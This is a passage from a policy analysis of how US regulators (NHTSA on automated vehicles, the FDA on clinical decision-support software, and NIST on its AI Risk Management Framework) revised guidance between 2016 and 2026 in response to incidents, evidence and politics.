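NHTSA would surely have heard of this crash without the order, because it was in the news within hours. The order added a legal duty to report the crash in full, and Cruise was penalized for failing to do so. The penalty was small compared with the maximum stated in the order. California's suspension, which took the cars off the road within weeks, probably hurt the company more.

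No federal guidance changed. This was an odd omission, because ADS 2.0 already covers what a vehicle might do after a crash. One action it suggests is moving off the road, which is what the Cruise car was trying to do when it dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA could easily have added a sentence advising developers to make sure first that nobody is under or against the vehicle. The recall and the penalty agreement applied only to Cruise. Other developers could read about both, but NHTSA did not turn the lesson into advice for them.

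### AV STEP and the AV Framework

Under Biden, NHTSA proposed a regulation that would have gone beyond crash reports, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies could have volunteered for a national programme in which independent assessors checked their safety processes and NHTSA received regular data. In return, they would have gained public recognition and, for unconventional vehicles, a route to exemptions from the safety standards. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to evaluate what testers said about their safety, and AV STEP would have partly met that request by covering companies that volunteered.

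The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office. NHTSA does not mention it in its July 2026 account of its work on automated vehicles. Part of the idea has since returned in another form. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes a July 2026 letter in which transportation secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme for automated vehicles that would override state laws. He also wanted safety management systems (a company's organised procedures for finding and reducing risks) to be mandatory, which AV STEP could not have achieved because it was voluntary.

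On 24 April 2025 the department announced its AV Framework, with three principles: prioritise the safety of vehicles already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. The framework was a programme of work rather than advice to developers. The department introduced the lighter crash-reporting order and a wider exemption programme alongside it that day.

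The exemption change fixed an unintended gap in NHTSA's regulations. NHTSA can exempt vehicles used for research and demonstrations from its standards, but its regulations had allowed this only for imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2025 it exempted more than 460 imported vehicles in over 360 projects. The change opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States, and NHTSA began granting requests for them.

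In June 2025 NHTSA also changed how it handles the exemptions that companies need for commercial use. It had been trying to write one set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, although the software might handle quite different roads a year later. Now it grants the exemption along with an initial "operational authorization", which it can widen or tighten afterwards. For example, it can approve a company's slow shuttles in one district and decide about faster roads when the company asks. The agency also published interim guidance on what to put in an application, because its staff had spent so long chasing missing information.

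This is a kind of learning. As with the FDA's 1996 proposal on software submissions, the agency learned from its own paperwork rather than from injuries. In July 2026, Zoox, which makes robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, received permission under the new arrangement to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

### What NHTSA stopped collecting

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025.

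| | Original order, 2021 | Third amendment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Update to a serious crash report | On day 10, then whenever there is news | Only when there is news |
| Level 2 crash whose only serious result is a tow | Reported | Not reported |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Any involvement, even without contact | Only if a vehicle strikes them |
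| Minor ADS crashes | All | Damage over $1,000, or the ADS vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another knows something different |
| Months with nothing to report | Confirmation required | No report |

The last two changes lose almost no information. The change on pedestrians and cyclists is easier to overlook and may matter more. For example, a car on Level 2 assistance might swerve around a cyclist and hit a parked van, without setting off an air bag or sending anyone to hospital. In 2021 the carmaker had to report such a crash within a day, because the cyclist had influenced the driving. Since June 2025 it has not had to report it at all, although the crash might be a good example of a system reacting late to cyclists.

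The property-damage rule mainly excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary or slow automated car. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on renewing the order, concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. A car that stops for no reason in a live lane is more likely to be hit. The agency still receives reports of the more severe of these crashes, and it relies on complaints and media reports for the rest.

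NHTSA gave two kinds of reason, one of which was experience. It had read thousands of reports since 2021 and found that some types of crash seldom led to follow-up, or happened in circumstances where the automation was unlikely to have mattered. That would be regulatory learning applied to data collection. But the agency published no count of the reports that had led to investigations, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

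The other reason was to reduce the paperwork burden on companies. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (Future Transport News' *Trump administration introduces new US automated vehicle framework*). NHTSA later estimated that dropping whole categories of paperwork had saved companies 5,639 hours a year, and that the remaining paperwork would take them 19,208 hours a year.

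Industry had asked for some of these changes. In November 2021 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, called the one-day deadline overly stringent and suggested a single report after five days. NHTSA adopted the five-day deadline three and a half years later. Simshauser, who signed the amendment, was general counsel of the robotaxi developer Motional when NHTSA served the original order on it. He therefore knew the burden on companies, but this does not show that he favoured his old employer. The NHTSA lawyer who took companies' questions in 2021 seems to have moved to industry, since Ford's contact in the 2025 order has the same name.

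Yet NHTSA also refused industry's largest request, which was from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), to stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether. The Alliance argued that Level 2 steering assistance was by then available in roughly half of new vehicles, and that companies had to review every crash they heard about to find the few they must report. It also wrote that a regime of that size ought to go through notice and comment. The last complaint is fair, because NHTSA can rewrite the order about as easily as it rewrites guidance, yet companies must obey the order.

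NHTSA kept the Level 2 reports, answering that they had informed numerous investigations and that the technology was still changing. It declined to add near misses because of the burden of reporting them. It plans to write the order into its regulations. If it doesn't, the order will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

Compulsory crash reporting survived a change of president and party, though in a reduced form. The new administration wanted to ease the burden on industry, but it kept the order and defended its least popular part. That decision is better evidence that the reports are useful than any of the agency's own praise for them.

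### What the reports led to

From June through December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 assistance. Its follow-up with companies from June 2025 to July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

These figures show that people at NHTSA read the crash reports and act on them. They don't show which technology is more dangerous, because companies report minor crashes only for ADS and nobody reports the miles driven. They also don't give the share of crashes that lead to a recall, because the recalls cover seven more months than the crashes. How many of the seven recalls would have happened without the reports is unknown, and NHTSA had a reason to present the numbers favorably, since it was seeking to make the order permanent when it published them.

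The order has worked as designed. NHTSA calls it an enforcement tool, meant to help the agency find defects quickly. A single detailed crash report can be very useful to an investigator, but someone drafting general guidance needs to know whether a problem is common to many companies, and the order was not designed to show that.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles about what he called "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) reported multiple cases of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He told developers to focus on the problem immediately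 and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

Morrison did not name a company or give a count. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggested that the details pointed to Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi fleet.

The letter fits the definition of a guidance document. It created no legal duty, but NHTSA used it to tell companies that it considers an inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency". Morrison added that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns. Developers that remember what happened to Cruise will not treat that warning as optional. The letter came within months of the incidents, even though the administration otherwise wanted fewer demands on industry. It matches recorded events more closely than any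 other federal document on automated vehicles since 2016.

The letter is much less useful as technical advice. Developers could learn from it that they must do better, but not how far from a fire engine a car should stop, or how quickly someone must be able to move the car. A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would fill in such details. As Fischer describes it, operators would have to run an emergency hotline that answers within 30 seconds. Officials could close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards. Mullin presented the bill as building on the letter.

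Most of these incidents probably never appeared in the compulsory crash data. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for three minutes without hitting anything, nobody has to report it. The same is true of two other recent problems that Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links to NHTSA's plans for new standards. Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed, which led the company to recall thousands of vehicles and suspend freeway service, and they repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Unless such an event ends in a collision, NHTSA has to learn of it from cities, the press, complaints or the company, as it did before crash reports became mandatory.

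### A replacement for ADS 2.0, chapter by chapter

At the end of July 2026, NHTSA opened a public docket to replace ADS 2.0, then almost nine years old. It had meant to revise the 2016 policy about once a year. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters on single topics as they become ready, take comments for a year or longer, and then combine the chapters into one document. The final text is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

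Working by chapter helps learning because the agency can publish advice on emergency scenes without first settling every other topic, and companies can act on a draft, as pump manufacturers did with the FDA's. But a change of leadership part-way could leave some chapters finished and others abandoned.

NHTSA had begun drafting the revision before the July letter, as it announced that same day in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Emergency responders had been one of nine topics at its workshop in November 2025, and in March 2026 it had held a public meeting with the heads of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox. The incidents more likely raised the priority of one topic than caused the revision.

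Two notes by Fischer list the topics expected in the new guidance. The first lists four, and Fischer (2026) adds software updates in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*.

| Planned topic | Incidents it matches | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency responders | The pattern in the July letter | Cities, the Mullin bill |
| What to do after a crash | The Cruise dragging | Already a topic in ADS 2.0 |
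| Remote assistance | Cars that nobody could move quickly from emergency scenes | Cities |
| Safety management systems | The Tempe crash, where Uber had no safety department | The new global regulation, Duffy's letter |
| Software updates sent to vehicles | No specific incident cited | Growing use of such updates |

All but one of these topics match a known failure, and ADS 2.0 would do much worse on this measure. But headings are weak evidence, since NHTSA could write a chapter on post-crash behavior that doesn't mention pedestrians under the car. Stronger evidence would be passages in the drafts that would have changed what happened in San Francisco or Tempe.

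It is hard to identify a single reason why safety management systems appear as a topic now. In 2019 the NTSB documented that Uber had lacked such a system at the time of the Tempe crash. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving that requires one, along with a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after deployment. American developers that sell abroad will face similar requirements anyway. The vote is the likelier reason, because the Tempe finding was more than six years old by then.

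In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) asked NHTSA to update its guidance to reflect first responders' experiences, including their inability to move vehicles quickly from emergency scenes, and to set out expectations for remote assistance. City staff see many incidents that the crash reports miss, so their comments may be the best evidence the drafters get.

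### Performance standards

NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it would begin work on binding performance requirements for automated driving. In December 2020, it had thought such requirements might be premature. Morrison told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Claims Journal, that the agency would first identify "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before Trump's term ends. One competency might be stopping for a school bus with its lights flashing. The law requires an objective test so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes.

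The public reasons for the standards differ by audience. The interview presents them as a response to mishaps. In the federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA cites a "patchwork of State laws" that developers must navigate and the need for federal leadership. The entry mentions no incident and classes the project as deregulatory. That label may be partly tactical, because a 2025 presidential order requires agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one, and deregulatory rules are exempt. Still, a national standard would normally override conflicting state standards for vehicle performance, which industry has wanted since at least 2017.

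Both motives can be real. Incidents may determine which behaviours NHTSA tests, while the wish for one national market explains why an administration hostile to regulation is writing a standard at all. The agenda scheduled the first notice, which would only ask for views, for October 2026. In early September, Fischer said that both the notice and the new guidance were still being prepared.

### The National Strategy

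On 3 September 2026 Duffy released the US Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), an automated vehicle strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The department did not number it, but Fischer calls it AV 5.0 and writes that it supersedes the policy statements going back to 2016. If that includes ADS 2.0, developers have no current federal list of safety topics until the new chapters arrive. In its docket, however, NHTSA treats ADS 2.0 as the text to be updated.

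The strategy has four goals: prioritise safety, provide regulatory certainty, promote American innovation, and make data and digital systems work together along interstate corridors. It continues a shift that began with AV 3.0, since it mainly lists what the government plans to do. The plans include exemptions, amendments to at least ten vehicle standards, rules for driverless trucks, shuttle trials in national parks and a $25 million study of rural areas. Lockridge (2026), in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, highlighted how the strategy might help autonomous trucks that cross state lines.

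Many of these items have little to do with crashes, and don't need to, because mirrors, for example, don't make a car without a driver safer. In its proposals so far, NHTSA has said it will keep the safety performance that the existing standards require while removing the parts that assume a human driver. Congress has pushed in the same direction. A committee quoted in NHTSA's *Research and Rulemaking Activities* wanted faster rules so that the country would "not cede leadership to global competitors".

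The announcement was openly partisan. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promised development "at the Speed of Trump" and complained of years of inaction under Biden. The complaint is mostly right about guidance. Biden's officials inherited the Tempe findings, which the NTSB had published in 2019, and left ADS 2.0 unchanged through the Cruise crash and more than three years of mandatory crash reports. But they also created the crash-reporting order, which Duffy's department has kept and now wants to make permanent, so the complaint is wrong about safety policy.

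### Enforcement first, guidance later

The dates support the view that data changed enforcement long before it changed guidance. Cruise recalled its vehicles about five weeks after the San Francisco crash. NHTSA opened the docket for new guidance two years and nine months after the crash, which was five years and one month after the first Standing General Order.

The gap comes partly from the law. NHTSA has a duty to act on defects, with the powers and staff to do so, and a company that ignores a defect can face penalties, but nothing obliges the agency to update its guidance. The Biden administration also chose to focus on AV STEP, which would have given NHTSA more information than any guidance could, but it finished the proposal too late to adopt it. A short update to ADS 2.0 in 2022 or 2024 would have been far easier, and a Republican successor might well have left it in place, as Biden's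 officials had done with ADS 2.0.

The compulsory crash reports led to investigations, recalls and a narrower order, but the incidents that have most visibly shaped the 2026 guidance plans, blocked ambulances and ignored flares, mostly fall outside those reports. In May, NHTSA refused to collect reports of near misses, reasoning that the order exists to identify crashes worth investigating. The refusal is defensible for that purpose, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence for writing guidance. Six weeks later, the agency was describing a national pattern of incidents for which it had no systematic count.

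## 2016–2026: when decision-support software counts as a medical device

The FDA probably has even less incident data on clinical decision-support software than NHTSA has on driverless cars at emergency scenes. When a doctor follows a program's bad advice, the patient's record may show only the doctor's decision. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices, but not those involving software that isn't legally a device. The FDA's guidance on which software counts as a device therefore affects both which products the agency reviews before sale and how much it can learn later.

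### The four criteria

Congress set the boundary in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA had already been leaving many low-risk programs alone, and the Act turned much of that practice into law, according to a webinar transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four criteria in the Act, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes in full. In plain words:

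1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

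Suppose a hospital buys a program that helps doctors choose an antibiotic for pneumonia. It reads the patient's symptoms, allergies and laboratory results from the medical record and lists three suitable drugs. The program meets the first criterion because it uses finished test results, but it would fail if it analysed the chest X-ray. It meets the second because symptoms and test results are medical information. It meets the third because a doctor reads the list, whereas a version for patients would fail. It meets the fourth if the doctor can see which guideline supports each drug, which patient data the program used and what was missing, and has enough time to check this information.

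Since 2019, the FDA has changed its position on whether the program would become a device if it named one drug instead of three.

### Two drafts and two final versions

The FDA published drafts in December 2017 and September 2019, under Donald Trump. It issued the final guidance in September 2022, under Joe Biden, and revised it in January 2026, during Trump's second term.

| | 2017 draft | 2019 draft | 2022 final | 2026 final |
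|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | "Pattern" not defined | "Pattern" not defined | A pattern is a series of repeated measurements | Occasional readings, such as routine vital signs, are usually not a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | No general test | No general test | What clinicians normally discuss | Also other information with well-accepted relevance |
| 3. Recommendations | Little beyond the Act's wording | May "inform" a decision but not "drive" it | No single outputs, risk scores or urgent uses | Single outputs still fail, with exceptions in enforcement |
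| 4. Independent review | User could reach the same conclusion unaided | User can understand the basis | Details of logic, data and testing; no urgent uses | Less detail; no urgent uses |
| Devices the FDA would leave alone | Some software for patients | Some low-risk software | No new group | Some single recommendations to professionals |

In the 2019 draft, the FDA borrowed a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, that ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output matters to the decision. The agency received 67 sets of comments. Some asked it to regulate fewer devices and some asked for more, while many found the scheme hard to apply.

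In 2022 the FDA dropped both the scheme and the proposed leniency. It now judged software by the form of its output and the urgency of the decision, so a program that named a single drug was a device even for a trivial infection. The law firm Akin Gump concluded in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* that the FDA had significantly narrowed the exemption. Seven members of Congress later complained that the FDA had abandoned its usual risk-based approach, as Fox reported in *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance*.

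### What happened to automation bias

The FDA justified the 2022 rules mainly by automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a machine's output. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA argued that doctors are more likely to accept software's advice uncritically when it gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the decision is urgent, because they have no time to consider anything else.

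Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias in 2026 or moved it to the fourth criterion. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) and another firm's note, JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, report that the agency removed it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* and Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) report that the agency moved it.

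The table compares the 2022 and current versions of the guidance, both transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics. The 2022 text is in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite its title, and the current text is in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of automation bias | Under criterion 3 | Under criterion 4 |
| Warning about urgent decisions | Under criterion 3 | Under criterion 4 |
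| Warning about single outputs | Under criterion 3 | Deleted |
| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | Left alone in some cases |
| Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm | Device | Device |
| Software that flags possible opioid addiction | Device | Example deleted |
| Research cited on automation bias | One paper from 2004 | The same paper |

Each side is partly right, because the FDA moved the definition and the warning about urgency but deleted the warning about single outputs. The deleted passage had given the agency's main reason for treating single recommendations as more dangerous than lists, and it would have fit poorly with the new policy. The FDA offered no evidence that the warning had been wrong.

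Under the 2026 text, a program that gives a single specific recommendation still fails the third criterion and is still a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, is close to the pneumonia program. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". If two drugs would suit a patient equally well, a program that names only one seems to fall outside the policy, even though that drug is as good a choice as the other.

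The change on urgent decisions is smaller than it looks, because the FDA removed urgency from the third criterion but still excludes urgent uses under the fourth, as it did in 2022. The text of 6 January kept a reference to urgency that the FDA had missed. A commentary in the National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight, and the FDA corrected it on 29 January.

FDA staff later made the limit more flexible at the agency's town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The guidance treats software that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours as a device, because the doctor would lack time to review the basis for the prediction. But staff said that some other predictions of harm within 24 hours might not make software a device, and that use in an intensive care unit would not by itself make a risk score one. Developers therefore have to judge for themselves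 what counts as urgent, or ask the agency.

### What researchers knew

By the time of the first draft, researchers had measured automation bias in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies that compared clinicians with and without decision support, and found that wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The best-known test of a decision-support product came out in June 2021, 15 months before the final guidance. Hundreds of US hospitals were using a model built by the medical-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it independently on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018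 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

For a randomly chosen pair of stays, one with sepsis and one without, the model gave the sepsis case the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model:

- flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 12% involved sepsis
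- missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%)
- caught 183 sepsis cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly.

The study covered one hospital system and did not measure automation bias or harm to patients, but it does show a limit of independent review. A doctor checking whether one alert makes sense for one patient can't tell that the model misses two thirds of cases. Discovering that requires testing the model on thousands of patients, which is a good argument for regulating such models before sale.

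Other evidence suggested that keeping useful alerts out of hospitals could harm patients. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis system at five hospitals. Among the patients with sepsis whom it flagged, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomized, so clinicians who responded promptly may also have given better care in other ways.

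Several experiments after 2022 strengthened the case for concern about automation bias:

- Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.
- Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly help.
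- Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians with training in AI to receive advice from a language model, with or without planted errors. Those who saw the errors scored 14 percentage points lower.

Jabbour's result counts against the fourth criterion, which relies on doctors to catch mistakes once they can see the basis for a recommendation. But picture-based explanations are harder to check than a cited guideline, so the result may not apply to the pneumonia program. All three experiments used more errors than a good product would make, so they can't show whether such software does more harm than good. None compared a single recommendation with a list, the distinction the FDA relied on in 2022.

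A later Michigan study of the Epic model (Kamran et al., 2024) found that much of its apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When the researchers used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 53% of the time.

The FDA cited none of this work in either final text. Its only research source on automation bias was a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. Cooley objected that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones. That is a fair criticism of the FDA's research, but later medical experiments also found automation bias. The FDA could have made a stronger case in 2022, and would then have had more to explain in 2026.

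### Objections to the 2022 version

The day after the 2022 guidance came out, Al-Faruque's *Legal expert* (2022) quoted a lawyer who called it a "disaster" for industry. The main legal objection concerns the third criterion. According to King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, that criterion, as Congress wrote it, requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and does not mention urgency, risk scores or the number of options. Congress addressed over-reliance separately, in the fourth criterion.

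According to the law firm Covington, the FDA appeared to emphasize the Act's use of the plural "recommendations". The plural is a weak basis for requiring a list, because under federal law plural words in a statute normally include the singular. The exclusion of urgent uses has a better legal basis, since a doctor who has no time to review a recommendation cannot review it independently, but that reasoning belongs under the fourth criterion.

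In April 2024 Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had exceeded the statute. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), he noted that the statute lets the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation, by an order after public comment, if the secretary finds it "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Cassidy complained that the FDA had expanded its authority without any such finding. He also asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed, and whether it had any reports of harm to patients.

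Cassidy's argument depends on how one reads the third criterion. The FDA needs the safeguard only for software that meets all four criteria, so if software that gives a single recommendation fails the third, the FDA can regulate it without an order. His question about evidence is harder to answer because the 2022 text contains no count of injuries or malfunctions, unlike the FDA's guidance on software validation, which drew on recalls.

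In February 2023 an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance because it differed so much from the draft the public had commented on. The law professor Barbara Evans filed a second petition on First Amendment grounds, according to BioWorld's *FDA’s guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. Scott Gottlieb, who had led the FDA when it issued the 2017 draft, warned that the agency's position could keep AI tools out of electronic medical records, RAPS reported.

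The agency restated its position in December 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*. It rejected both petitions on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, according to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration’s Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025).

### Objections to the 2026 version

On 6 January 2026 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation in AI. The guidance hardly mentions AI, except as one of the methods a developer might have to describe.

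The FDA revised the guidance without first inviting public comment, using its procedure for minor "Level 2" revisions. Its regulations normally require it to take comments in advance on "Level 1" guidance. Arnold & Porter thought the changes were large enough to suggest Level 1, which might give opponents grounds to sue, but noted that the choice of procedure could also mean the changes were less important than Makary suggested. Cassidy had complained in 2024 that the FDA made policy through guidance without giving people enough chance to comment. The FDA gave them less chance in 2026 than in 2022, though the result was closer to what he wanted.

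Gonzalez and Newberger asked whether the FDA had put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores that nobody has properly validated could harm patients. The FDA also now asks developers to give doctors less detail. In 2022 it asked for background on the software's inputs, logic, data and testing. It still recommends describing each, but the description of the method can now be more general, and developers should avoid "information overload". A shorter explanation may be more useful to a busy doctor, but it gives an expert less to check.

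The new policy may also reduce the evidence available for the next revision. If the FDA doesn't enforce the device rules for a risk score, the developer presumably faces no pressure to report malfunctions. A model that performed as badly as Epic's could stay in use until a university decided to test it.

### The wellness revision

On the same day, the FDA revised its general wellness guidance, which covers low-risk products such as fitness trackers. In July 2025 it had warned the company WHOOP that a wristband feature for estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Less than six months later, the revised guidance listed a very similar wristband as an example of a wellness product.

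Under the revised policy, a wearable may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without breaking the skin if the maker intends the figures only for wellness. It must not make claims about disease or prompt specific treatment, and figures that resemble clinical ones need validation. It may suggest seeing a doctor but must not label the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expected this to confuse users.

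The warning and the revision came under the same administration, so the reversal could reflect learning, but the FDA cited no new trial or experience with the wristbands. More likely, Makary overruled the device staff's approach, which would mean the change was politically directed even without an election.

### Legal correction or political direction

The 2026 revision partly corrected a legal weakness. The FDA removed urgency from the third criterion, where the Act does not mention it, and relaxed its test for medical information, which had also gone beyond the Act's wording. Both changes respond directly to the critics, though removing urgency made little practical difference.

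The practical change is greatest for software that gives a single recommendation. Here the FDA kept the reading of the Act that Cassidy and the petitioners had attacked, but chose not to enforce it in some cases. Covington therefore saw no fundamental deregulatory shift. Because the FDA did not accept that the Act exempts these products, developers rely on FDA policy rather than the statute, and the FDA can withdraw that policy as easily as it issued it.

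The timing also suggests that the law alone did not cause the revision. In June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which made the 2022 guidance harder to defend. The FDA still defended it in January 2025, but a year later it loosened some of the same positions, as the National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) observed. The agency's leadership had changed during that year, while the statute stayed the same.

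Political direction better explains when the FDA acted and how it presented the change, while the legal objections help explain which passages it changed. Neither version is a good example of regulatory learning. The FDA had a plausible safety concern in 2022 but cited little evidence for it, and it relaxed the guidance in 2026 after the evidence of automation bias had grown.

### Plans for updating AI devices

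The FDA's policy on predetermined change control plans has had a much calmer history. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. This is slow for AI software, which developers may want to retrain often. In a change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

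For example, the maker of an authorised sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The plan could require each new version to catch at least as many cases as the previous one on a fixed set of test records, without raising more false alarms. If a version failed, the company could not release it under the plan. Adapting the alarm for children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

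The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, under Trump. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, under Biden. The agency issued draft guidance on AI devices in 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The second Trump administration reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same basic approach.

The policy on software updates lasted because manufacturers get faster updates while the FDA still sets the conditions in advance, and because Congress settled the agency's authority. Injury data don't explain why it lasted. The FDA's older recall figures, which traced most software recalls to changes made after release, are a good reason to examine updates carefully, but the policy's main aim was to avoid a new review for every improvement. With decision-support software, the dispute is over whether the FDA has authority at all.

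The plans matter only for software on which the FDA enforces the device rules. If the agency has decided not to enforce them for a risk score, the developer can retrain the score at any time without having a plan or telling the FDA.

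## 2023–2026: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the order to revise it

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. By early December 2026 NIST did not appear to have published a draft of the new text, so there is no second version to compare with the first. But version 1.0 contains little about two of the three subjects.

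### The statute and version 1.0

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, update it periodically, and define the aspects of trustworthiness. Congress named many of those aspects itself, including safety, privacy, security, fairness and bias. The Act was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over Donald Trump's veto. He had vetoed the bill over other provisions.

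NIST released version 1.0 under Joe Biden, after a process much like the one it had used for its Cybersecurity Framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Its discussion of risk describes harms AI might do to people, organisations and the environment, but names no particular accident.

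NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what its output means
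- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair: its developers and users keep harmful bias under control.

These can conflict. For example, protecting privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST leaves such choices to the organisation and does not prescribe how much risk to accept. But if a system is already doing severe harm, or could cause a catastrophe, NIST says the organisation should safely stop developing and using it until the danger is under control.

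The framework's core has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

- **Govern** covers policies and responsibilities. The retailer names a manager who can switch the software off.
- **Map** covers the context. The project team notes that the software learned from ten years of the company's own hiring decisions. One member points out that many parents have gaps in their employment history.
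- **Measure** covers testing. The team runs the software on old applications from people who went on to do the job well. It rejects 24% of those with a gap and 8% of those without.
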